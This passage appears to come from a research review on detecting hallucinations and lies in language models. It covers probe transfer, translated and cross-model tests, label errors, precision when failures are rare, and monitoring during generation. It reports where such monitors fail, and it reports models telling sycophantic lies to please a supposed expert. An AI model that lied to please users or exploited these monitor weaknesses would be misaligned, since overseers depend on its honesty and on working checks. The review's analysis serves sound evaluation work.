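Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, obtained a more favourable result, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write pairs of true and false statements of four kinds: definitional, empirical, logical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and took a fifth set, about ethical behaviour, from an existing collection. Linear probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and carried over well to the other four.

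Probes trained on the five kinds of statement failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55 on both. In one test, the model answered a science question and then saw it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred another answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the other test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this dishonest role scored only about 0.28 on ordinary statements, because it had learned to flag true ones. Under Orgad and colleagues' scoring rule, that score would be 0.72.

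To explain why some probes carried over and others did not, Ying and colleagues compared their weights. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights learned from datasets A and B, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, their measure is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure is cosine similarity with less weight on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. It explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. The measure helps to explain a failure but is less useful for predicting one, because calculating $w_B$ requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and an operator who had those could train a probe on them instead.

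A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. This is the closest result to one trained detector that covers several criteria, since stating a falsehood and abandoning an answer to please a user are different failures. Ying and colleagues argue that earlier researchers were too quick to treat failed transfer as proof that no general direction for truth exists. They think general and specialised directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of both.

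Failed transfer proves little about what the hidden states contain. But a probe trained on many subjects at once can also succeed by adding up specialised directions. Suppose one feature indicates truth in law and another indicates truth in medicine. A probe that adds the two would work on both subjects but perform at chance on history if truth there depended on a third feature. Good results on the training subjects do not rule this out, so the combined probe also needs testing on subjects left out of its training.

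The two studies also set different tasks. Orgad and colleagues used probes to detect a model's own mistakes, while Ying and colleagues gave the model five kinds of statement, which may have been easier to classify. Model size is less likely to explain the difference in results, because Ying and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Their results also suggest that further training of the same model can weaken a detector. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, probes trained the same way scored 0.62 and 0.59.

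### Translated questions

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) tested a detector in four languages. The detector summarises each layer's hidden states with statistics such as size, spread and sparsity, passes the sequence of summaries through a small neural network, and combines six classifiers to produce a score. The table gives its AUROC on two datasets, first for Mistral-7B and then for Llama2-7B.

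| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 / 0.986 | 0.983 / 0.983 |
| French | 0.962 / 0.958 | 0.955 / 0.949 |
| Bangla | 0.891 / 0.884 | 0.876 / 0.863 |
| Amharic | 0.785 / 0.762 | 0.758 / 0.734 |

Scores were lower than in English by 0.02 to 0.03 for French, 0.09 to 0.12 for Bangla and 0.20 to 0.25 for Amharic. Alvi and colleagues attribute the weak result for Amharic to the language models, which were trained on little Amharic and are poor at recalling facts in it. If they are right, the hidden states for Amharic text contain less information for any detector to use.

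These falls measure transfer from English only if the classifiers learned from English examples alone, which Alvi and colleagues do not state plainly. They say the method needs no language-specific fine-tuning, but that could be true even if the classifiers learned from translated examples, because the language models stay frozen throughout. If they did, the table shows that the procedure can be refitted for each language, with worse results where the model itself is weaker.

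Gemini 2.5 Flash produced all the non-English tests by translating the English datasets. Alvi and colleagues checked 100 examples per language from each dataset and judged 96 per cent of the translations accurate. Three of the researchers speak Bangla, but for French and Amharic they relied on translating the text back into English, which can miss unnatural phrasing. The translated questions also keep the subjects of the English ones. One Amharic question, for example, is about which film used the song "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme. Amharic speakers' own questions would cover different subjects, and Alvi and colleagues acknowledge that such questions might reveal problems their tests miss.

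Translation may also preserve shortcuts that a detector can use. In the paper's version of TriviaQA, the correct answers are the dataset's own reference answers, while Gemma-2-2B wrote the false ones. A detector could score well partly by telling these two sources apart, and some of the differences between them would probably survive translation.

### A different language model

A detector trained on one model's hidden states does not normally work on another's. The models may have different numbers of layers or features, and even when the sizes match, the twelfth number in each model's hidden state may represent different things.

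Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, address this with a detector called LOTUS. At nine middle layers, they record the highest value of each feature across the tokens of a response, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the percentiles of its change from one layer to the next. This produces three tables $X$ with layers as rows and features as columns. They compress each one to a small table $G$:

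$$G=U_L^{\top}\,X\,U_F.$$

The matrix $U_L$ combines layers and $U_F$ combines features. Sharma and colleagues choose both matrices without labels, preserving as much of the variation as possible. The three small tables contain a total of 896 numbers for every response, whichever model produced it. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns from labelled responses.

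Sharma and colleagues fit $U_L$ and $U_F$ to each model separately, so the 896 numbers still have different meanings in different models. To convert the new model's numbers, they fit a linear regression that predicts the old model's numbers from them, using unlabelled pairs of responses from the two models. The old classifier can then score the converted numbers.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

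| Trained on → tested on | Dataset | New detector for the tested model | Transferred with conversion | Transferred without conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
| Qwen → Llama | TyDiQA | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama → Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama → Qwen | TyDiQA | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

With conversion, the transferred detector lost only 0.02 to 0.06 compared with one trained on the new model's labelled responses. The loss was 0.02 to 0.04 when Sharma and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same question, so the transferred signal reflected more than question difficulty. Transferring a detector this way could save a lot of labelling when an operator replaces a model.

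However, the experiment changes only the model and keeps the same dataset. The results on new questions suggest that losses would be larger if both changed at once. *CHORD* (2026), which also studies detection across models, warns that a detector that transfers on only one type of data may be exploiting features of the task. It therefore uses seven benchmarks, ranging from trivia and mathematics to programming and software tool use.

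Using an observer model avoids the conversion, because the detector always uses the observer's hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted one probe for all six models whose responses they checked. Averaging its score with their text detector's gave an AUROC between 0.858 and 0.934 for each model. The labelled training data included responses from all six models, so these figures don't measure performance on an unseen model. However, a separate test that left out one of the six found little drop in performance.

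### Unfamiliar answers and wrong answers

A detector that needed only normal examples would avoid much of the work of labelling errors for each new task. LUNA's transition score works this way for altered inputs, and ReGA counts transitions only in harmless texts. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) extends the idea to false answers by adapting two methods designed to detect when a classifier receives an unfamiliar input.

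A model can answer unfamiliar questions correctly and repeat familiar misconceptions, so unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of error. Text can also differ from the detector's reference data but resemble the model's training data. If an operator collected normal examples only from cookery, ordinary legal answers would look abnormal, even if the model had been trained on a great deal of law.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them unfamiliar. It gets 30 per cent of the unfamiliar questions wrong and 5 per cent of the familiar ones.

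| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 30 | 70 |
| Familiar | 45 | 855 |

A detector that recognised unfamiliar questions perfectly would raise 100 alarms, 70 of them false, and miss 45 of the 75 errors. Its AUROC for errors would be only 0.66, even though unfamiliar questions are six times as likely to produce an error. Since its recognition of unfamiliar questions is already perfect, raising the AUROC would require information about which answers are wrong.

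### Why correct examples alone are not enough

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealised setting, correct examples are usually not enough to detect hallucinations. They represent each possible world by the set of statements that are true in it, which they call a language. One language $K$ in the list $L_1, L_2, \dots$ describes the actual world. They represent the language model by the set $G$ of all statements it can produce, and it hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

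At each step, the detector receives one more true statement, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether particular statements belong to $G$ or to any world on the list. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if, whichever world is actual and whatever the model can produce, all its guesses are right from some step onwards. It doesn't have to identify that step.

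For example, suppose statement $n$ is "entry $n$ exists" in a public catalogue that may end at some number or go on for ever, and the model asserts that every entry exists. The detector first receives only statement 1, repeatedly. The catalogue might end there, so a successful detector must at some point guess that the model hallucinates. Statement 2 then repeats until the detector makes the same guess for a catalogue of two entries, and so on. If this continues for ever, every entry exists and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does. No detector can therefore succeed for this list of worlds.

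According to the theorem, hallucination detection is possible for a list of worlds exactly when language identification is possible for that list. In language identification, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, a learner receives the same stream of true statements and has to settle on the right language. A learner that can do this can also detect hallucinations by looking for statements that the model can produce but that lie outside the identified language.

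The other half of the proof shows how a learner could use a hallucination detector to identify the language. Examples of true statements eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true statement, but they never rule out a candidate that contains all of $K$ plus some false statements. Karbasi and colleagues therefore give the detector each remaining candidate as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that contain false statements, and the learner picks the first candidate on the list that is consistent with the examples and not flagged.

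Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections of languages can be identified. Each language needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that does not fit inside any smaller language in the collection. The endless catalogue has none, because any finite set of its entries also fits inside a catalogue that ends. Few collections meet this condition. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, those a finite automaton can recognise.

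(Karbasi and colleagues' own introductory example is mistaken. They take the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on as the possible languages, and state that no detector exists for this collection. But the smallest number in each language identifies it, and that number eventually appears in the stream, so a detector does exist.)

Labelled errors remove the obstacle. If the stream contains every statement, labelled true or false, the detector can start by guessing that the model does not hallucinate and change its guess when a false statement that the model can produce appears. In the catalogue example, if there were only five entries, "entry 6 exists" would eventually arrive labelled "false". Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable list of worlds, and they take the result as theoretical support for training with expert feedback.

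The negative result applies less directly to practical detectors than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns a verdict on everything a model can produce, whereas most detectors judge one answer at a time. Correct examples are enough to judge a single statement, even in this setting. The detector calls the statement false until it appears in the stream of examples, so its guesses are right from some step onwards. This method would be useless in practice because it rejects every true statement that hasn't appeared yet. But it shows that the impossibility comes from having to judge an unlimited set of outputs.

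The definition of success is also far stricter than an operator's. The theorem requires every guess to be right from some point on, so a detector that kept misjudging one answer in a hundred would fail, even though it could be very useful in practice. The detector also can't use hidden states, token probabilities or the frequency of repeated answers, because it can check only whether the model is able to produce a statement. Karbasi and colleagues make other simplifications, such as assuming error-free examples and unlimited computing power, which they say strengthen the negative result because real conditions are harder.

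The positive result offers even less assurance of transfer. The proof requires every false statement to arrive with a label eventually, and the detector only checks the model against the labelled ones it has received so far. The detector never has to generalise from a labelled error to a new one, and the paper does not establish how many labelled errors it needs. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that labelled errors from FinQA would help a detector find errors in TAT-QA.

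## What the reported accuracy figures measure

An AUROC compares a detector's scores with the labels on a particular set of answers. It shows how the detector would perform in use only if the labels are right and the answers resemble those users receive. Several recent studies have found that common tests of hallucination detectors use wrong labels, unrepresentative answers, or both. Even when both conditions are met, an AUROC doesn't reflect how often failures occur, which largely determines how many alarms are false.

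### Labels from matching words

Few teams can afford to have people check thousands of answers, so most use a program to compare each answer with a reference answer. A popular choice is ROUGE-L, a measure that its designer intended for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $l$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, the score is

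$$F=\frac{2l}{m+n}.$$

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) examines a common rule that labels an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. In one example, a model replies that Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. The reply has 12 words and the reference is "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule labels a correct answer a hallucination. When the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes. If the reference is one word, even a correct answer scores below 0.3 when it is longer than five words.

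To compare this rule with human judgement, three volunteers checked 200 answers by Mistral-7B to questions from Google searches. They agreed that an answer was wrong for only 40 per cent of those ROUGE flagged, compared with 74 per cent of those GPT-4o-mini flagged. Janiak and colleagues had deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers. Its precision was 63 per cent across all of Mistral's answers, with GPT-4o-mini's labels as the reference.

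They then scored existing detectors twice, once against the ROUGE labels and once against the judge's labels. The table gives the average AUROC over three sets of questions. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of several answers to the same question differ, and effective rank measures how many directions the hidden states spread over.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE → judge | Mistral-7B, ROUGE → judge |
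|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Average token score | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9 per cent drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, for the average token score on one of Mistral's datasets. The paper calculates that percentage by dividing the drop by the lower number. As a share of the original AUROC, the drop is 31 per cent. Semantic entropy's AUROC changed much less than that of most other detectors.

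Under ROUGE labels, answer length was the best detector in the table for both models. To see how this can happen, suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions, each with a one-word reference, using three words for half of them and twelve for the rest. ROUGE would wrongly label the 50 longer answers as hallucinations, so a detector that only counted words would have an AUROC of 1.

Detectors that respond to length without being designed to do so benefit in the same way. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) notes that the probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, so a detector based on it tends to rate long answers as uncertain. In Janiak and colleagues' tests on the two models, EigenScore had correlations with length of 0.83 and 0.89, and effective rank had correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. Effective rank resembles the D-Score, so its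 correlation with length adds to the suspicion that the D-Score partly measures length.

The evidence partly supports Janiak and colleagues' further claim that simple length measures can match sophisticated detectors under better labels. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and when the prompt included five worked examples, the variation in length across repeated answers scored 0.751 for Llama, close to the 0.773 of semantic entropy. But the length of a single answer scored 0.671, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found that length measures ranked last once a language model supplied the labels. Length is therefore a necessary baseline, but it probably doesn't perform nearly as well as the best detectors.

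### Judge models, refusals and unit tests

A judge model can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but its labels depend on the criterion in its instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria that researchers often confuse. For an answer $a$ with claims $c$ and a reference $R$, the first is faithfulness to the reference:

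$$y_{\text{faith}}=1 \quad\text{if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R\not\models c.$$

Here 1 means a hallucination, and $R\not\models c$ means that the reference does not support the claim. The second criterion is factual correctness:

$$y_{\text{fact}}=1 \quad\text{if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ contradicts } R \text{ or is specific and false.}$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "William Shakespeare". The answer "William Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon" is a hallucination under the first criterion, because the reference does not mention his birthplace, but not under the second. Faithfulness is the right criterion for a summary of a supplied document, but for general questions with short reference answers it penalises a model for adding true details.

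Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers by three open models for factual correctness, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them. The two people's labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Every automatic method agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two people agreed with each other. The seven judge models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. For most combinations of judge and answering model, replacing a faithfulness prompt with one about factual correctness improved agreement with the human labels and made the errors less one-sided. A judge's general ability did not by itself determine how strongly the faithfulness prompt biased it.

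Refusals cause a related problem. Janiak and colleagues' judge had a separate category for them, but the researchers counted them as hallucinations. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama declined to answer 692 of 3,610 Google questions and 924 of 4,150 from SQuAD. The researchers' accuracy figures imply that refusals made up about 27 per cent of the answers labelled as hallucinations in each set. A detector can score well on these cases by recognising "I don't know", but users can notice a refusal without a detector.

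Reported accuracy figures may often partly measure how well detectors pick up expressed uncertainty, rather than confident errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tested existing detectors on two models and found that they gave higher scores to answers that expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. It also reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should keep expressed uncertainty separate from confident errors, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

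Unit tests avoid the problems of wording and refusals, since a program either passes or fails. But they cover only the inputs their writers included, so a faulty program can pass. LUNA's labels for programming tasks came from such tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including the programming sets HumanEval and MBPP, and used GPT-4o-mini to label every answer. A judge that reads a program without running it could miss an error that a test would expose, or catch one that the tests do not cover. The two studies' AUROCs on HumanEval are therefore not directly comparable, even though the problems are the same.

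### Answers the model never wrote

Some test sets supply a true and a false answer to each question, so there is no need to label a model's output. The experimenters feed both answers to the model and record its hidden states. SAPLMA's statements, AbnorDetector's hallucination test and MULTIHALUDET's questions all work this way, and these detectors have some of the highest published scores.

Errors are probably easier to detect in ready-made answers than in answers the model generates itself. A model generates tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability, including when it makes an error. A false answer from another source may be text that the model would almost never generate, and the model's hidden states may then reflect how unexpected the text is. A detector that relies on this signal would do little to catch the model's own confident errors.

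The true and false answers may also differ in wording because they come from different sources, as in MULTIHALUDET's version of TriviaQA. Azaria and Mitchell found little sign of such cues in the wording when they trained their classifier on BERT's representations of SAPLMA's statements, but few later studies include a comparable check.

### Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only control

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a comparison around this check in *PARALLAX*. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven more models. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contained a ready-made answer. They classify the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live, meaning that a model wrote the answers freely and someone labelled them afterwards.

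Their control, TxtEmb, uses no hidden states or token probabilities. It measures how similar the wording of two answers is, giving more weight to rare words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They argue that if a detector that uses hidden states does no better than TxtEmb on the same data, its score is not evidence that hidden states reveal hallucinations.

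The most direct evidence comes from DRIFT, a detector introduced in the same paper. It averages an answer's hidden states at each of four layers in the upper part of the model, calculates the difference between each pair of averages, and classifies the result with a logistic regression. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions. An operator who relied on the first figure would have greatly overestimated how well DRIFT works on the model's own answers.

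The control itself is less convincing because, according to the paper's formula, TxtEmb compares the false answer with the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. A true answer copied from the reference will match it perfectly, which could explain much of the 0.98 even if nothing in the wording of the false answers shows that they are false. A classifier trained on the answers alone, as in Azaria and Mitchell's check, would be a fairer control.

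Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that such cues explain a substantial part of the field's reported progress, but their results support a narrower claim. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods scored 0.58 or less even with ready-made answers, including SAPLMA at 0.54, so whatever cue was present did not help most detectors. Their warning is justified for the six methods that scored 0.86 or more.

They also call RAGTruth an unsolved problem, on the grounds that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. But their main table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78 on that dataset, and Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.69 on its question-answering part with another model. The paper has other inconsistencies. It gives DRIFT's score on HaluEval as 0.96 in one table and 0.91 in another, and it describes TxtEmb as performing at chance on live data but lists its score on HaluBench as 0.77.

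The results on HaluBench look much better, with SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaging 0.88 across twelve models. However, all twelve appear to have been given the same 500 answers, since the paper lists a single set with exactly 250 true and 250 false. If so, at most one of the models can have written them. The answers may not have been constructed in pairs, but the test doesn't show whether a detector can find the errors of the model whose hidden states it uses.

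### When failures are rare

Failures make up a far larger share of most test sets than of ordinary use. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) notes that SAPLMA's statements include equal numbers of true and false ones for each topic. In Valjakka and colleagues' sample, 72 per cent of the answers to HotpotQA questions were hallucinations. A company that deploys a capable model may see a failure rate of a few per cent.

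Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 5 per cent of them are false. A detector catches 80 per cent of the false answers and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the true ones. It therefore flags 400 of the 500 false answers and 950 of the 9,500 true ones. Only 400 of its 1,350 alarms are correct, a precision of about 30 per cent.

The detector could still be worth using. Only 100 of the 8,650 answers without an alarm are false, an error rate of 1.2 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Whether that justifies checking the other 1,350 answers depends on how much harm an error would do.

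In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is false, the detector catches a share $t$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the true answers, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The same detector, with $t=0.8$ and $f=0.1$, gives very different results as failures become rarer:

| Share of answers that are false | True alarms per 10,000 answers | False alarms per 10,000 answers | Precision |
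|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it depends only on $t$ and $f$ at each threshold. Each of these is a share of one group, so the relative size of the groups does not affect it. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with these values of $t$ and $f$ would have an AUROC of about 0.93. Few hallucination detectors have reached that on a model's own answers, yet most of this detector's alarms would be wrong if 5 per cent of answers were false.

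*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect for attacks on AI agents. When 2 per cent of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80 per cent of them, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6 per cent, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. Precision was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when they were all difficult. An operator therefore needs a test with a realistic mix of harmless cases as well as a realistic failure rate.

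### Precision, calibration and a limit on false alarms

The area under the precision–recall curve, which Manakul and colleagues used to score SelfCheckGPT, does change with the failure rate, so it is more informative about a particular use but harder to compare between tests. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.77 on this measure for one medical model. That model hallucinated in 76.5 per cent of its answers, so guessing would have scored 0.765. The detector's AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing. Gupta and Buscaldi's score of 0.362 was more impressive, because only 2.4 per cent of their tokens began a hallucination and guessing would have scored about 0.024.

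A curve also covers many thresholds that an operator would never use. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for finding early cancers in endoscopy images, warns that neither kind of area under the curve shows the burden of false alarms by itself. To show that burden, evaluators have to report results at a threshold an operator might choose.

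One way to do this is to fix the false-alarm rate in advance. Suppose the operator in the example can tolerate false alarms on only 1 per cent of true answers. With the same bell-shaped scores, the detector would catch 42 per cent of the false answers instead of 80 per cent. It would raise 210 true alarms and 95 false ones, a precision of 69 per cent. Two detectors with equal AUROCs can differ greatly at such a strict threshold, because one may rank most cases well and still give a few true answers its highest scores.

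Calibration concerns whether the scores can be read as probabilities. If a detector gives 1,000 answers a 30 per cent chance of being false, about 300 of them should be. *HalluScan* measures this with the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into ten groups $B_b$ by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the observed frequency:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed}(B_b)-\text{predicted}(B_b)\bigr|.$$

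A detector can have a low calibration error without being able to tell true answers from false ones. In the example, a detector that gave every answer the same 5 per cent chance of being false would be perfectly calibrated.

Calibration also depends on the failure rate. A probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements might correctly give an answer an 80 per cent chance of being false under those conditions. The evidence has then raised the odds of falsehood from even to 4 to 1. If only 5 per cent of answers are false in use, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same evidence raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent. An operator who relied on the 80 per cent figure would withhold many good answers. Correcting the scores is simple if the operator knows the real failure rate and if true and false answers each look the same to the probe as they did in training, but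 both conditions need checking.

### Which results concern recent models

Most published figures, including those for LUNA and PoLLMgraph, come from small and often old open models. *OpenHalDet* covers more recent models from the Llama and Qwen families, and each model wrote its own answers. In its tests, the ranking of detectors changed with the task and the model, and access to hidden states raised the best achievable score but did not reliably make detectors better.

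There are fewer results on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DRIFT on two versions of DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 0.77 with the smaller version and 0.87 with the larger on HaluBench. But if the models were reading other systems' answers, these figures don't show whether a detector can find an error in the models' own reasoning.

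*BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most informative test of a recent large model. Thirteen experts wrote 1,000 questions in English and Russian about pages from financial reports, scientific papers and similar documents. Each question requires several steps, such as combining figures from different rows of a table, and the page contains everything needed to answer it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75.1 per cent correctly (83.0 per cent in English and 70.2 per cent in Russian).

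The best detector of Gemini's errors had an AUROC of 0.79. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.62, where guessing would score 0.27. The detector was clearly better than chance, but an operator who wanted to catch most of the errors would have to accept many false alarms. Outsiders cannot access Gemini's internal signals, so the researchers used a proxy to test the detectors that need them. The result is therefore weak evidence of what Google could achieve with full access.

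The test has several strengths. The model wrote the answers itself, and people who checked 200 of the verdicts by the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 198. The reference answers are weaker. In a separate check of the questions left after filtering, they scored 84.4 per cent for quality. If that means about one reference in six is faulty, a good part of Gemini's apparent 25 per cent error rate could be correct answers labelled as wrong. A detector that rightly passed those answers would score lower for doing so, so its true AUROC could be higher than 0.79.

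### What a convincing test would look like

A convincing test would use questions that people had put to a deployed model, together with the model's answers. *HalluScoring 2026* (2026) describes a competition for detecting hallucinations in Arabic that meets part of this standard. People labelled 14,059 answers from 17 models, and the organisers hid the test-set labels from the competitors. But the dataset's organisers had selected questions that consistently triggered hallucinations, so the failure rate is unrealistic.

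When failures are rare, people have to check many answers to measure how many failures the detector catches. A random sample of 200 answers with a 5 per cent failure rate would contain only about 10 false ones, which is far too few. Testers could reduce the work by checking every alarm and only a sample of the other answers. In the example with 10,000 answers, they might check all 1,350 alarms and 1,000 of the 8,650 answers without one. They would then know the precision exactly. They would estimate the number of missed errors at about 100, give or take 58, so the share of errors caught would be between roughly 72 and 90 per cent. The checkers would need written rules for refusals and for true details missing from the reference, and they should not see the detector's scores.

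The detector's settings, including its threshold, should be final before anyone sees the test labels. LUNA's best-of-180 figures show how much choosing settings afterwards can inflate a method's reported results. Li and colleagues set a better example by fixing their layer, comparisons and tolerable loss before the main analysis used the true labels. Fixing the threshold matters as much as fixing the method. In the study of hijacked agents, a recurrent network had the higher AUROC, 0.936, but the threshold meant to catch 80 per cent of attacks caught only 68 per cent in the test.

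The data used to build the detector should leave out whole subjects, and the results should be reported separately for each of them, since an average can hide a subject on which the detector is no better than chance. The detector should also be compared, on the same answers, with a word count and a classifier that uses only the text. If it beats both at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept, on the natural mix of true and false answers, its score is good evidence that it would find failures in use.

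## Whether a warning comes early enough to act on

An accurate alarm can still come too late. If a detector checks only finished answers, the operator can withhold a bad one, but only after the model has taken the time to write it. If the model controls a browser or a robot, it may have sent an email or left a stove on before the alarm comes. Monitoring during generation scores the incomplete output token by token or step by step, so an alarm can come before the end.

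Early alarms matter most in long answers, where one error often leads to more. Most of the unsupported claims Chakrabarti found came right after another unsupported claim, so stopping at the first might have prevented many of the rest. But a detector has less evidence partway through an answer than at the end. For example, "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon, or so many people believe" looks like an error until the last five words.

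### What an alarm can trigger

How early an alarm must come depends on what the operator does with it. Abstaining, where the program replaces the answer with "I don't know", requires an alarm before the user sees the text. Many chatbots display each token as soon as the model generates it, so an invented date may be on the screen before the detector flags it, unless the program briefly holds the text back. Asking a person takes longer and is hard to do during a real-time conversation.

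The program can also try to repair the output. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, describes RvLLM, a system that checks a response against rules for its subject area and retries or abstains if the response breaks one. Another option is to search for evidence about the flagged claim. Ferrando distinguishes such checks from predictive monitoring, which estimates the chance of a violation before it happens, such as a robot carrying out an unsafe instruction. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

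### The first broad benchmark

Xie and colleagues began by testing whether early detection was possible. They took 50 outputs known to be unsafe and cut them off after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the text. From the first quarter alone, human checkers identified 88 per cent of the false answers to TruthfulQA and about 71 per cent of the toxic texts, while automatic judges identified 64 and 78 per cent respectively. The human checkers recognised only 8 per cent of the faulty programs from the first quarter and 15 per cent from the first three quarters, since a program can go wrong on its last line.

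The pilot gives no false-alarm rate, because every fragment came from an unsafe output, and a checker who called everything unsafe would have scored 100 per cent. TruthfulQA also makes early detection easy, because a model that repeats a misconception tends to do so at the start of its answer. When asked how the Sun's position at birth affects personality, Llama immediately answered that it has a major impact, whereas the first error in a long biography could come anywhere.

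The benchmark itself compares eight methods:

- one that raises alarms at random, for comparison
- SelfCheckGPT, adapted to each task
- four that use token probabilities: the average and maximum entropy, and the average and maximum likelihood
- a "box-based" method, which records the range of values that neurons near the output normally take and raises an alarm when new values fall outside it
- a "quantitative" method, which groups normal internal states into clusters and measures how far a new state is from the nearest centre

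Xie and colleagues applied these to five open models from the Llama family and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The seven datasets covered question answering, toxic text, translation and programming. The five metrics were AUROC, running time, safety gain (the harm that alarms prevent), residual hazard (the harm that remains) and availability cost (the useful output lost to alarms).

On the open models, the box-based method usually had the highest safety gain in question answering and translation, and Xie and colleagues recommend it where safety is vital. But it achieved this by raising very many alarms. On TruthfulQA, the method's AUROC was 0.40 for Llama and 0.30 for Alpaca, worse than chance. A detector that flagged every answer would leave no residual hazard, so a high safety gain is weak evidence that a method can recognise failures.

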